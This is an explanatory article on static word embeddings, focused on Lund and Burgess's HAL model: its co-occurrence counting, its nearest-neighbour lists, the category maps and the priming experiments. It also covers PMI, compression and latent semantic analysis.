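# What word embeddings encode: clusters of similar words and vector arithmetic, from Lund and Burgess onward

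## Background: word vectors, contexts and similarity

A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word. A computer program calculates the numbers from a large body of text, using the other words that appear around the word. The numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so the words in a vocabulary have neighbours, with distances and directions between them. Embeddings are central to large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). Those models compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs. The subject here is the older and simpler static embedding, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, so "mouse" the rodent and "mouse" the computer device share one vector.

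Two explanations of what these numbers encode are well known. In 1996, the psychologists Kevin Lund and Curt Burgess built a model in which words that can replace each other in text lie close together. Word2vec, a program that Google researchers released in 2013, became famous because subtracting one word's vector from another's seemed to isolate a relation, such as male to female. Both findings rest on counts of neighbouring words, though they look quite different.

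### Meaning as a position on rated scales

The idea that a meaning could be a point in space is older than the computing power needed to find that point from text. In *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957), the psychologist Osgood, with George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum, used people's ratings instead. Each subject rated concepts such as FATHER on seven-step scales between opposite adjectives, such as happy to sad, hard to soft, and slow to fast. The ratings for a concept together fixed a point in what Osgood called a semantic space, and the distance between two points measured the difference in meaning between the two concepts.

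In the first large study, 100 students rated 20 concepts on 50 scales, a thousand judgements each. Many of the scales overlapped heavily, since students who rated a concept as good usually also rated it as pleasant, fair and clean. Osgood applied factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces overlapping scales with a few independent ones, and found three main factors: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (fast or slow). Together they accounted for almost half of the variation in the ratings, and evaluation alone accounted for about a third. The rest was partly noise and partly, Osgood thought, further dimensions that the study had not isolated. Three numbers describe a concept only coarsely, since two concepts that people rate as equally good, strong and fast get the same three numbers, however different they are in other ways.

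### The distributional hypothesis

In the same decade, linguists supplied a source of coordinates that did not require raters. In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) set out to describe a language by where its parts occur relative to one another, without appeal to meaning. He defined a word's distribution as the sum of all its environments, and an environment as the set of other elements around the word, each in its position. A linguist can then estimate meaning from distribution, because "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution".

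Harris's example was "oculist" and "eye-doctor". As one collects more sentences, the two words turn up in almost the same places, except in sentences that mention both, such as one explaining that an oculist is an eye-doctor with a fancier name. "Lawyer" shares only some of these places. Harris proposed giving people a sentence about having one's eyes examined by the same oculist for twenty years and asking them to replace "oculist" with any word they like, without asking which words mean the same. They will often offer "eye-doctor" and seldom "lawyer".

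Harris claimed only a rough correspondence, and the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had suggested the pair of words to him, doubted that anyone could establish distributional correlates of meaning. Lenci and Sahlgren point out in *Distributional Semantics* (2023) that Harris never stated the general principle that later writers credit to him, the distributional hypothesis. In their version, the semantic similarity of two words is a function of the similarity of their linguistic contexts.

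The slogan for the hypothesis comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote in *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930–1955* (1957): "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". By "company" Firth meant the words that stand next to a word. Part of the meaning of "ass" is that it habitually appears in phrases like "you silly ass", and part of the meaning of "cows" is that it occurs with "milk", while "tigresses" does not. Harris, in the oculist example, was interested in the words that could stand in a word's place. Textbooks tend to cite Firth and Harris together, but Brunila and LaViolette, in *What company do words keep?* (2022), found that their theories of meaning are distinct and diverge in many ways.

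### From counts to distances

To turn the hypothesis into numbers, one chooses a context window, the span of words around a given word, say four to the left and four to the right. Two words co-occur when one falls inside the other's window. A program slides the window through the text and fills in a table with a row for each word, a column for each context word, and in each cell the number of co-occurrences. A word's row is its vector. Here is an invented table with three contexts:

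| | drink | pour | drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| tea | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| road | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The most obvious way to compare two rows is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points. One subtracts the rows, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. Coffee and tea differ by 1, −1 and 0, so the distance between them is √2, or about 1.4. The distance between coffee and road is √(64 + 36 + 81), or about 13.5.

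The usual alternative is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of the cell-by-cell products of the two rows. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For coffee and tea, the dot product is 8 × 7 + 6 × 7 + 0 × 0 = 98 and the lengths are 10 and about 9.9, so the cosine is 0.99. Coffee and road have no context in common, so their dot product and cosine are both 0. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. A word's nearest neighbour is the word at the smallest distance or with the highest cosine, and coffee's nearest neighbour is tea by either measure.

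On real counts, the choice of measure can change which of two words is closer to a third. Jurafsky and Martin print part of a table of co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia. "Digital" occurs near "computer" 1,670 times and near "data" 1,683 times. For "information", the counts are 3,325 and 3,982. "Strawberry" occurs near neither, but it occurs near "pie" 60 times. Over the six columns they show, the cosine between "digital" and "information" is above 0.99, and the cosine between "digital" and "strawberry" is close to 0. Yet by straight-line distance "digital" is closer to "strawberry" (about 2,370) than to "information" (about 2,850), because "information" is a more common word and has larger counts. Cosine ignores the length of the vectors and compares only their proportions. If every vector is first rescaled to length 1, both measures put the neighbours in the same order, because the squared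 distance is then exactly 2 − 2 cos(v, w).

### Associates and substitutes

The small table shows two kinds of co-occurrence. The 8 in the cell for coffee and drink records first-order co-occurrence, which means that the two words appear together. The rows for coffee and tea are similar because the two words appear with the same other words, which is called second-order co-occurrence. Coffee and tea could have nearly identical rows even if no sentence in the corpus contained both. *Towards a Theory of Semantic Space* (Lowe, 2001) describes similarity in these models as a second-order regularity and traces it to the idea that one word can replace another in context.

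The distinction is between associates, which tend to appear together without being interchangeable, such as "cradle" and "baby" or "coffee" and "cup", and substitutes, which can fill the same place in a sentence, such as "road" and "street". Linguists call the first relation syntagmatic and the second paradigmatic. Osgood had already insisted that association was no measure of meaning, because "bread" makes people think of butter but does not mean butter. Substitution is an imperfect measure too, since opposites such as "good" and "bad" can both go with "news" and can therefore have very similar rows.

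Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, shows how different the two relations can be by using two models to find the neighbours of "knife" in the same ten million words of English. One model compared words by the passages, each about 150 words long, in which they occurred. Its neighbours included "cut" and "blade", and also "Noni" and "Nimuk", the names of a boy and a dog in a story in which a knife plays a key role. The other model compared words by the two words on either side of them. Its neighbours included "hammer", "shovel", "pencil" and "hat", and the only one it shared with the first model was "spoon".

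Most embeddings fall between these extremes. Words that often occur close together also share many of their surrounding words, so associates can have similar rows too. In a set of word2vec vectors shown by Jurafsky and Martin, the neighbours of "sweet" include "honey", "candy", "juice" and "chocolate", none of which could easily replace "sweet" in "a sweet taste".

### Correcting for chance

Raw counts are seriously flawed because common words co-occur with everything. We learn almost nothing about a word from its large count next to "the". According to Lowe, the ten most frequent English word stems, including "the", "be" and "of", make up over a quarter of the 100-million-word British National Corpus.

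The standard remedy is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, the logarithm of how much more often two words co-occur than they would by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

P(x) and P(y) are the shares of the text that the two words make up, and P(x, y) is the probability of finding them together. A score of 0 means that the words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and each additional point doubles how often they occur together relative to chance.

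Church and Hanks, in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (1990), applied the measure to 15 million words of news reports. "Doctors" occurred 1,105 times and "nurses" 241 times. If words were placed at random, "nurses" would appear at any given distance after "doctors" about 0.018 times in the whole corpus. Church and Hanks counted 30 cases within a window of five words, which is about 1,700 times as many and gives a score of 10.7, the base-2 logarithm of 1,700. This score is somewhat too high because a five-word window leaves four possible positions for the second word. Correcting for that lowers the score by 2, and the pair still occurs over 400 times as often as chance predicts. "A" came shortly before "doctors" 41 times, more often than "doctors" came before "nurses". But "a" is so common that the corrected score is about −1, or half of what chance predicts,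 which makes sense because "a" does not go with plurals.

PMI is biased towards rare words. Lowe notes that if two words only ever appear together, their score is higher the rarer they are, so a few chance co-occurrences can look like a strong association. Church and Hanks left out every pair that they had seen five times or fewer.

When the cells contain PMI values, a word's row shows how strongly the word is associated with each context, and substitutes are words with similar rows. In a larger news corpus, where a parser had picked out verbs and their objects, Church and Hanks report scores with "drink" of 9.7 for "coffee", 8.9 for "tea", 9.9 for "beer" and 9.3 for "wine". These four words have vectors near one another partly because they all have high scores with "drink".

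### Compressing the table

A full table is unwieldy because each row may have 10,000 to 50,000 numbers, most of them zero. In practice, people often use vectors of a few hundred numbers. One way to get these short vectors from the long rows is to use eigenvectors, the independent patterns that make up a symmetric table of numbers. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue that gives its strength.

The coffee table is small enough to show the procedure. First take the dot product of every pair of rows, which gives a symmetric table T of how much the words overlap:

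| | coffee | tea | road |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 100 | 98 | 0 |
| tea | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| road | 0 | 0 | 81 |

An eigenvector v of this table T is a list of weights, one per word, that satisfies T v = λ v. Multiplying the table by the list gives the same list scaled by a number λ, the eigenvalue. This table has three eigenvectors. The strongest, with an eigenvalue of about 197, gives coffee a weight of 0.71, tea 0.70 and road 0, and could be labelled "drinks". The second has an eigenvalue of 81 and gives weight only to road. The weakest, with an eigenvalue of about 1, gives coffee and tea weights of opposite sign, 0.70 and −0.71. Each cell of the table can be rebuilt by multiplying its two words' weights by each other and by the eigenvalue, then adding the results for the three eigenvectors.

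Compression drops the weak patterns. Without the coffee-against-tea pattern, each word needs only two numbers, each of which is the word's weight in a remaining pattern times the square root of that pattern's eigenvalue. Coffee becomes (9.98, 0), tea (9.87, 0) and road (0, 9). The new vectors reproduce the table almost perfectly. Drinks and roads are as far apart as before, but the distance between coffee and tea has shrunk from 1.4 to 0.1, so the two drinks are hard to tell apart.

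Real systems do the same on a larger scale, using a closely related method, singular value decomposition, when the rows and columns of a table stand for different things. The table of word-by-word statistics that the short vectors approximate is called the target matrix. Compression preserves strong, widespread patterns in this matrix but may lose faint distinctions. A relation such as male to female therefore shows up in short vectors only if it affects the counts strongly enough.

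### Two accounts of what the vectors encode

According to the proximity account, embeddings mainly encode which words are used in similar ways. The evidence for this is which words have vectors near each other.

On the arithmetic account, embeddings also encode relations between words as consistent differences between vectors, called offsets. The offset from "king" to "queen" should therefore be roughly the same as the offset from "man" to "woman".

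Clusters of similar words and matching offsets are separate properties of a set of points, and an embedding can have either, both or neither. If "man" is at (0, 0), "woman" at (0, 1), "king" at (5, 0) and "queen" at (5, 1), then "man" and "woman" are nearest neighbours, as are "king" and "queen", and the offsets from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" are both (0, 1). If "queen" moves to (5.6, −0.8), it is still one unit from "king" and every word keeps its nearest neighbour, but the two offsets no longer match. If instead "man" is at (0, 0), "woman" at (0, 10), "king" at (1, 0) and "queen" at (1, 10), the offsets match, but the nearest neighbour of "man" is "king". The two properties are hard to tell apart in practice because "queen" usually lies close to "king", so a search that takes a small step from "king" may arrive at "queen" even if the step was in the wrong direction.

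## Lund and Burgess's model: interchangeable words lie close together

Lund and Burgess, of the University of California, Riverside, developed HAL (hyperspace analogue to language) to model semantic memory, the store of word meanings built up through experience. Burgess thought of Osgood as the father of such models, but Osgood's experimenters had to pick the scales in advance and hope that these captured enough of the meaning, and each new word or scale required another round of human judgements. HAL needs no raters because its scales are the other words in the text. In *Producing high-dimensional semantic spaces from lexical co-occurrence*, Lund and Burgess (1996) called this choice of scales "if not principled, at least no longer arbitrary".

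*Using High-dimensional Semantic Spaces Derived from Large Text Corpora* (Burgess and Cottrell, 1995) introduced a symposium at which Hinrich Schütze and Thomas Landauer also presented models that derive meanings from large bodies of text.

### From a moving window to a distance

The program moves a window through the text one word at a time, ignoring the ends of sentences, and gives each pair of words inside it a co-occurrence value. For adjacent words this value equals the window's width, and it falls by one for each word between them. HAL normally uses a window of ten words, so adjacent words score 10 and words with nine others between them score 1. In *Semantic and Associative Priming in High-Dimensional Semantic Space*, Lund, Burgess and Atchley (1995) chose ten as a compromise, since a narrow window misses links across long phrases and a wide one picks up many accidental pairs.

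Lund and Burgess illustrate the procedure with a window of five words and the sentence "the horse raced past the barn fell". (The sentence is grammatical, though most readers stumble over it. The horse that fell is the one that somebody raced past the barn.) Each row of the table records the words that came before the word at the start of the row:

| | barn | fell | horse | past | raced | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
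| barn | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| fell | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| horse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| past | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| raced | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

In the row for "barn", "past" scores 4 because one word separates it from "barn". "Raced" scores 3 and "horse" scores 2. "The" occurs twice before "barn". The adjacent one scores 5, and the one at the start of the sentence has four words between it and "barn", so it scores 5 − 4 = 1. The cell for "barn" and "the" holds the sum, 5 + 1 = 6.

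The counts depend on word order, so the row for "the" has a 0 under "barn", which never comes before "the" in this sentence. The column for "barn" records the words that come after it, and its only nonzero entry is the 5 from "fell". HAL joins the row and the column into one vector, which for "barn" is (0, 0, 2, 4, 3, 6, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0). With a vocabulary of 70,000 words, each vector has 140,000 numbers. Keeping the two halves separate preserves some information about grammar, since a noun will usually have a large count for "the" in the first half and a smaller one in the second.

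Next, the program rescales all vectors to the same length. The distance between two words x and y is then

distance(x, y) = (Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|^r)^(1/r)

where the sum runs over all the numbers in the vectors. Setting r to 2 gives the ordinary Euclidean distance. Setting r to 1 gives the city-block distance, which adds up the differences as if one had to walk along a grid of streets. Coffee and tea in the earlier invented table are 2 apart by this measure, compared with √2 by Euclidean distance. Squaring gives large differences extra weight, so a few columns can dominate a Euclidean distance more easily than a city-block one. The units of distance in HAL are arbitrary, and only comparisons between distances mean anything.

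Rescaling corrects for how common a word is, but not for how common its contexts are. The cells are still raw counts, with no correction such as PMI, so columns for words like "the" have a large influence.

Most of the 140,000 numbers turned out to be unnecessary. Lund and colleagues ranked the columns by how much they varied from word to word and found that variance dropped sharply over the first hundred and was very low by the two-hundredth. They kept 200 columns and got results similar to those from the full vectors.

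Lund and Burgess gathered the text, about 160 million words, in February 1995 from Usenet, a large collection of internet discussion groups. They liked Usenet because it was plentiful, covered almost every subject and was conversational and noisy, much like speech. They counted any string of characters that occurred at least 50 times as a word, which produced the vocabulary of about 70,000. Only about half of these were in a standard computer dictionary, and the rest included names, slang and misspellings.

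### Nearest neighbours

In their first experiment, Lund and Burgess picked 20 words at random from the middle of the frequency range, which excluded both grammatical words and rare technical terms. For each one they calculated the Euclidean distance to every other word in the vocabulary and looked at the closest. They printed the five nearest neighbours of six of these words:

| Word | Five nearest neighbours |
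|---|---|
| jugs | juice, butter, vinegar, bottles, cans |
| leningrad | rome, iran, dresden, azerbaijan, tibet |
| lipstick | lace, pink, cream, purple, soft |
| triumph | beauty, prime, grand, former, rolling |
| cardboard | plastic, rubber, glass, thin, tiny |
| monopoly | threat, huge, moral, gun, large |

The neighbours of "leningrad" are all places, and three of the neighbours of "cardboard" are materials. Other words have neighbours that are much less clearly related to them. Lund and Burgess describe the relation between "monopoly" and "threat" as associative, but it is hard to see how "monopoly" relates to "gun", or how "triumph" relates to most of its neighbours. Some of the odd neighbours make more sense as substitutes than as words with similar meanings. "Thin" and "tiny" do not mean anything like "cardboard", but all three can come before "box".

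Lund, Burgess and Audet (1996), in *Dissociating Semantic and Associative Word Relationships Using High-Dimensional Semantic Space*, list further examples of the same mixed quality. The neighbours of "gallon" include "liter", "pound" and "megs" (short for megabytes), all units that people put after a number. Those of "woman" are "girl", "man", "child", "piece", "huge", "woman's" and "cow". Neighbours like "piece" and "huge" probably appear partly because the model uses raw counts, which give very common context words a lot of weight in the distance. These neighbours, like "woman", often come soon after "a".

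This test was fairer than choosing pairs by hand, because any of the 70,000 words could have appeared as a neighbour. But Lund and Burgess judged the lists by eye and gave no overall score for the 20 words, so the experiment does not show how often the neighbours are good.

### Maps of categories

In the second experiment, Lund and Burgess calculated the distances between the vectors of about thirty words for animals, body parts and places. They then used multidimensional scaling, a method that arranges points on a flat map so that the distances on the map match the original distances as closely as possible. The places formed their own group. The animals and body parts were also well separated, except that "tooth" landed among the animals. Lund and Burgess attributed this to teeth being a particularly noticeable part of an animal.

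Two-dimensional maps like this one are weak evidence by themselves. Reducing thousands of dimensions to two must distort many of the distances, and Lund and Burgess drew the lines that separate the groups on the published map. They had also picked the words informally, from three categories that people write about in very different ways. The explanation for "tooth" came after the result, and one could have told a similar story about "leg" or "ear".

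Burgess (1998), in *From simple associations to the building blocks of language*, recognised the problem with the maps and checked them in the full space. He compared the distances between words in the same group with the distances between words in different groups, and found a reliable difference for every map in the paper. Burgess and Lund (1997), in *Representing Abstract Words and Emotional Connotation in a High-dimensional Memory Space*, also found a reliable difference for each group they tested, which were foods, vehicles, clothes and two groups of more abstract words, one emotional ("love", "hate", "happy") and one legal ("judge", "law", "crime").

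These checks show that the clusters do not exist only on the flat map. They are less exact than they look, because the statistical test treats the distances as independent observations even though each word takes part in many pairs. They also compare average distances, so a group can count as tighter than its surroundings even if several of its members have their nearest neighbour in another group. No such test can make up for the choice of categories, since groups that differ in subject, such as foods and vehicles, are easy to tell apart.

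In Burgess's maps of grammatical classes, nouns, verbs, prepositions and determiners (words like "the" and "her") each occupied their own region. "Sketch", which can be a noun or a verb, lay on the border between those two regions. Among the determiners, "a", "an" and "the" formed one group, "this", "these" and "those" another, and "her", "his", "our" and "their" a third. Past-tense verbs such as "threw", "ate" and "knew" were separate from participles such as "taken", "stolen" and "grown". The exception was "seen", which lay closer to the past-tense verbs than other participles did. Burgess attributes this to the many people on Usenet who wrote "I seen it".

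The grammatical clusters fit the idea of interchangeability well, since words of one class can fill the same places in a sentence. The determiners in "a dog", "this dog" and "her dog" are all in the same place, yet the three kinds of determiner have different vectors, so words further away must also contribute. These maps also make it harder to interpret distance purely as a difference in meaning, since "threw" and "ate" are near each other because of their grammar.

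Burgess and Lund also ran a test that did not rely on small, hand-picked groups. They took 1,486 words that people had rated on seven-point scales, condensed each word's vector into 140 numbers, and used these numbers to predict the ratings. The predictions accounted for 65% of the variation in concreteness, 53% in imageability (how easily a word brings a picture to mind) and 28% in pleasantness. With 140 predictors and 1,486 words, random numbers would account for about 9%, so all three results are well above chance. But HAL's vectors predicted pleasantness least well, even though it is the closest of the three to Osgood's good-or-bad factor, which was by far the strongest in his ratings. This may be because pleasant and unpleasant words can often take each other's place, as "good" and "bad" do.

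### Road and street, cradle and baby

HAL's vectors consist entirely of co-occurrence counts. Lund and Burgess argue that how close two words are in HAL nevertheless depends on whether one can replace the other, not on how often they occur together.

Two words with similar meanings can have similar vectors even if they seldom occur together. "Coffee" and "tea" often occur together and "road" and "street" seldom do, but the vectors in each pair look alike. Lund, Burgess and Audet found "road" and "street" within the same ten-word window only 74 times in the 160 million words, compared with 1,497 times for "man" and "woman". The vectors for "road" and "street" are still almost identical, with a distance of 170 in the 1995 experiments. Words that go together can be much farther apart. The distance was 575 for "coffee" and "cup" and 542 for "light" and "lamp".

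This is because distances in HAL are second-order, meaning they compare the words' whole vectors. The counts of "street" near "road" fill only two of the 140,000 positions in the vector for "road", one for "street" coming before "road" and one for it coming after.

Lund and Burgess use two pairs of sentences to explain what such a distance measures. A child can sleep on the bed or on the table, so "bed" and "table" are substitutes. They therefore tend to appear in the same contexts and have similar vectors. "Cradle" and "baby" are associated but not substitutes, since a child can sleep in the cradle but "the child slept in the baby" is nonsense. Lund and Burgess conclude that the vectors "capture the substitutability, the semantic similarity, of word relations".

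The examples illustrate the idea but are weak evidence for it, because a different sentence can reverse them. "Baby" can replace "cradle" in "rock the cradle", but replacing "bed" with "table" in "make the bed" changes the meaning of "make" from tidying to building. Interchangeability is a matter of degree and depends on how many contexts two words share over the whole text, as in Harris's comparison of "oculist" and "eye-doctor". The quotation also treats substitutability and semantic similarity as the same thing, although "thin" and "cardboard" show that words can have one without the other. Evidence for the argument has to come from larger sets of words, and Lund and Burgess looked for it in experiments on how quickly people recognise words.

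### Distances and reaction times

People recognise a word faster when they have just seen a related one, an effect psychologists call priming. In the usual experiment, a participant sees a word, the prime, and then a string of letters, the target, and decides as quickly as possible whether the target is a real word. Seeing "cat" first, for example, speeds up the response to "dog". If distances in HAL correspond to relations in human memory, people should respond faster to a target when its prime is close to it in HAL.

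Lund and Burgess tested this in the third of their 1996 experiments. They used related and unrelated word pairs from an earlier priming study by Chiarello and colleagues, in which the target appeared a quarter of a second after the prime. They built six versions of HAL, with windows of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 words, and measured the distances in each with three values of r (1, 1.5 and 2). Distance correlated significantly with reaction time in all 18 combinations. Lower values of r generally did better, and the best result came from an eight-word window and the city-block distance (r = 1).

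The correlations ranged from a little over 0.2 to about 0.36, so even the best accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in reaction times. These correlations are modest, but people's own judgements may not do better. Lund and Burgess cite a study by Fischler, who found a correlation of 0.31 between human estimates of similarity and the size of the priming effect. The best-scoring combination may not be the best in general, because Lund and Burgess chose it from 18 using a single set of pairs. Burgess was still normally using ten words and Euclidean distance in 1998. The pairs also included unrelated controls, so some of the correlation may reflect the gap between related and unrelated words rather than finer differences among the related ones.

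The year before, Lund and colleagues had tried to separate similarity from association. They used three kinds of word pairs: similar but not associated, such as "table" and "bed"; associated but not similar, such as "mold" and "bread"; and both, such as "uncle" and "aunt". For each kind, they calculated how much closer the targets were, on average, to related primes than to unrelated ones. They also used the pairs in an ordinary priming experiment with 64 students.

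| Kind of pair | Distance, related | Distance, unrelated | Difference | Priming in students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar only | 347 | 413 | 66 | 30 ms |
| Associated only | 322 | 339 | 17 | 11 ms |
| Both | 331 | 391 | 60 | 28 ms |

In both HAL and the students, the differences were statistically significant for similar pairs and for pairs that were both similar and associated, but not for pairs that were only associated. Lund and colleagues concluded that similarity causes priming and that HAL's vectors encode similarity rather than association.

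This conclusion is firmer than the results justify. Associated pairs had the shortest average distance in HAL of the three kinds of pair, at 322. The difference between them and the unrelated pairs used for comparison was small (17) because the unrelated pairs were also unusually close, at 339. The statistical analysis also did not show that the effect depended on the kind of pair, since the differences of 66, 17 and 60 did not differ reliably from one another (p = 0.28).

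Lund and colleagues were uneasy about the unrelated pairs, since other researchers had found priming for associates. In the 1996 study with Audet, they shuffled the words into new unrelated pairs and repeated the experiment with 22 students. This time the students showed priming of 43 milliseconds for associated pairs, 37 for similar pairs and 38 for pairs that were both. The difference in HAL for associated pairs was again not significant, at 18, compared with 37 for similar pairs and 78 for pairs that were both.

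HAL's result held up, but it no longer matched the human one. Lund and colleagues took this as further evidence that HAL responds to similarity rather than association. That reading is reasonable, but it weakens an argument from their first study, where they had offered HAL's close match with the students as evidence that it was a plausible model of human memory. They also noted that associated pairs were slightly closer than unrelated ones in every run, and that it would be premature to say HAL's vectors contain no associative information.

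The distinction between similar and associated pairs was more successful in a dispute over another experiment. The psychologists Shelton and Martin had found priming for associated words but not for words that were only similar. When Lund and colleagues measured the distances between these pairs in HAL, several of the "associated" ones were very close, including "road" and "street" at 170 and "girl" and "boy" at 215. Some of the "similar" ones were distant, such as "maid" and "wife" at 580 and "peas" and "grapes" at 541. Lund and colleagues suspected that Shelton and Martin's similar pairs had not been similar enough. Burgess reports that McRae and Boisvert later repeated the procedure with unassociated pairs that people had rated as more similar, and found clear priming. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the distances had led to a prediction that could have failed.

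Günther, Dudschig and Kaup (2016), in *Predicting Lexical Priming Effects from Distributional Semantic Similarities*, point out that most earlier studies started with word pairs known to produce priming and then checked whether the words were close together, which would miss close pairs that produce no priming. They instead drew pairs semi-randomly to cover the range of similarities evenly, and tested them on German speakers. Similarity in a HAL-type space predicted reaction times in both experiments, while similarity in latent semantic analysis, a model that counts which documents a word occurs in, predicted them in only one. Their space differed from the original HAL in using a three-word window, PMI and compression, so the result supports the general approach rather than Lund and Burgess's particular settings. They also cite a re-analysis by Jones and colleagues of several older experiments,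 in which HAL was better at predicting priming between similar words and latent semantic analysis was better for associated words.

### A case where the distances point the wrong way

People respond faster to "stripes" after "lion", although lions have no stripes. The usual explanation is that "lion" brings "tiger" to mind, and "tiger" brings "stripes". McKoon and Ratcliff had proposed instead that "lion" and "stripes" are weakly but directly related. In *Mediated Priming does not Rely on Weak Semantic Relatedness or Local Co-occurrence*, Livesay and Burgess (1998) used HAL to decide between the two explanations. First they confirmed the effect with 45 students, who read words like "stripes" aloud in an average of 589 milliseconds after words like "lion" and 598 after unrelated words.

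In HAL, however, pairs like "lion" and "stripes" were further apart than unrelated pairs such as "breeze" and "stripes". Pairs that were further apart also tended to show more priming, with a correlation of 0.43. Livesay and Burgess concluded that "lion" and "stripes" were not directly related and that "tiger" must link them. That follows only if the distances in HAL are right. One could equally conclude that HAL had failed to detect a weak relation.

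Lowe and McDonald (2000), in *The Direct Route*, give a reason to prefer the second conclusion. They built another semantic space from 100 million words of British English, replacing the raw counts with a measure that corrects for chance. In their space, the average cosine was 0.21 for pairs like "tiger" and "stripes", 0.16 for pairs like "lion" and "stripes" and 0.08 for unrelated pairs, which is the same order as in the reaction times. When they went back to raw counts, the three kinds of pair no longer differed reliably, though they could not reproduce HAL's reversed order either. The failure therefore seems to come from how HAL calculates distances, not from the idea that related words lie close together. But "lion" and "stripes" are hardly interchangeable, so if their weak association is enough to bring them closer, distances in the better space do not reflect interchangeability alone.

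### Do associated words occur together?

Many psychologists believed that people associate words because they have often encountered them together. Lund, Burgess and Audet tested this on 389 pairs from a published collection of word associations, in which people had responded to a word with the first one that came to mind. They took the five most common responses to each word and compared the rank of each response with the number of times the two words had co-occurred in HAL's ten-word window.

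Over all 389 pairs, the correlation was 0.25. They then split the pairs by distance. The correlation was 0.48 for the 67 pairs in which the response was among the first word's 50 nearest neighbours in HAL. For the other 322 pairs it was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Burgess concluded that co-occurrence reflects association only between words that are similar.

With this many pairs, a gap between 0.48 and 0.05 is very unlikely to be an accident, but its interpretation is more doubtful. All of the pairs were strong associates, so the study compared strong associations with slightly weaker ones and did not test how associated pairs differ from unrelated pairs. Lund and colleagues also used raw counts without adjusting for how common the words are. "Holy" and "cow" co-occurred 64 times and "man" and "tall" 49 times, but "man" is so common that chance alone would produce many of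 those 49. A measure like the one Church and Hanks used would separate these two pairs much further. Word frequency may therefore have hidden some of the association that Lund and colleagues failed to find among the 322 pairs. They also acknowledge that the cutoff at 50 neighbours was arbitrary.

### Neighbourhoods are not definitions

Burgess and his colleagues also tested whether people could identify a word from a list of its neighbours. The neighbours of "frightened" were "scared", "upset", "shy", "embarrassed", "anxious" and "worried", and those of "beatles" were "original", "band", "song", "movie", "album" and "songs". People gave the exact word about 20% of the time, and their wrong answers were reliably close to it in meaning.

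A success rate of 20% is impressive with tens of thousands of words to choose from, and it shows that the neighbours are good clues. But the people in the experiment already knew what the words meant. Someone who answers "beatles" after reading six words that include "band", "song" and "album" is using knowledge of pop music that the words bring to mind but do not contain.

Burgess wrote that the neighbourhoods are "more connotative than denotative", meaning that they suggest what a word is about without stating what it refers to. A dictionary would describe the Beatles as an English quartet of musicians, but the list of neighbours gives no such definition. Some neighbours are near-synonyms, but most are not, and Burgess thought of them as cues that could help people retrieve a meaning from memory. By 1998 he was reluctant to call HAL a semantic model and preferred the term "context space".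 One of his reasons was that the distance between "cop" and "arrested" helps predict how people will read a sentence that begins "the cop arrested", although a police officer and an arrest are not similar in any ordinary sense.

The list for "beatles" also casts some doubt on the idea that neighbours are substitutes. "Band" can replace "Beatles" in many sentences, but "songs" and "album" usually cannot, and are probably on the list because they share a subject with it. Each neighbour's distance from "beatles" is a single number, which does not distinguish what the Beatles were (a band) from what they made (songs and albums).

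## How window, weighting and compression decide which words are neighbours

HAL's neighbours include both substitutes and associates, and the mix depends partly on how Lund and Burgess built their table. Other choices of window, weighting and compression give a word different neighbours, even from the same text.

### Counting words by document

*From Frequency to Meaning* (Turney and Pantel, 2010) classifies vector models by the structure of the table they start from. In HAL's table, both rows and columns stand for words. Latent semantic analysis (LSA) instead has a column for each document, and each cell records how often a word occurs in that document. Two words have similar rows if they tend to occur in the same documents.

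Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, wanted to explain how schoolchildren learn 10 to 15 new words a day, more than direct teaching and the day's reading seem to account for. They suspected that each passage also teaches readers a little about words that are not in it. Their text was an encyclopedia for young students with 30,473 articles. They used up to 2,000 characters of each, 4.6 million words in all, and made a row for each of the 60,768 words that occurred in at least two of these samples. Each cell contained

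ln(1 + count) / entropy of the word

The logarithm makes the tenth occurrence of a word in an article count for less than the first. The entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how evenly a word's occurrences are spread over the articles, where p is the share of those occurrences in each article. It is 1.4 for a word that occurs once in each of four articles and 6.9 for a word that occurs once in each of a thousand. Dividing a word's row by its entropy does not change the row's direction, so this step has no effect on cosines by itself, but it gives widespread words less influence on the patterns that compression keeps.

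Landauer and Dumais then used singular value decomposition to reduce each row to 300 numbers. An invented table, with the weighting left out, shows what this can do:

| | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| gears | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| brakes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| semantic | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| grammar | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Gears" and "brakes" never occur in the same article, so their cosine is 0. The table contains three patterns: the two motoring articles taken together (eigenvalue 3), the language article (eigenvalue 2), and the contrast between the two motoring articles (eigenvalue 1). Removing the weakest pattern changes both "gears" and "brakes" to (0.71, 0), which raises their cosine to 1. "Semantic" becomes (0, 1), and its cosine with "gears" is still 0. The two car parts are now neighbours because each occurs with "car".

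The test was 80 questions from the synonym section of the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). Each question gives a word, such as "enormously", and asks which of four others is closest to it in meaning: "appropriately", "uniquely", "tremendously" or "decidedly". The program chose the option with the highest cosine to the given word and scored 64.4%. A large sample of applicants to US colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5%.

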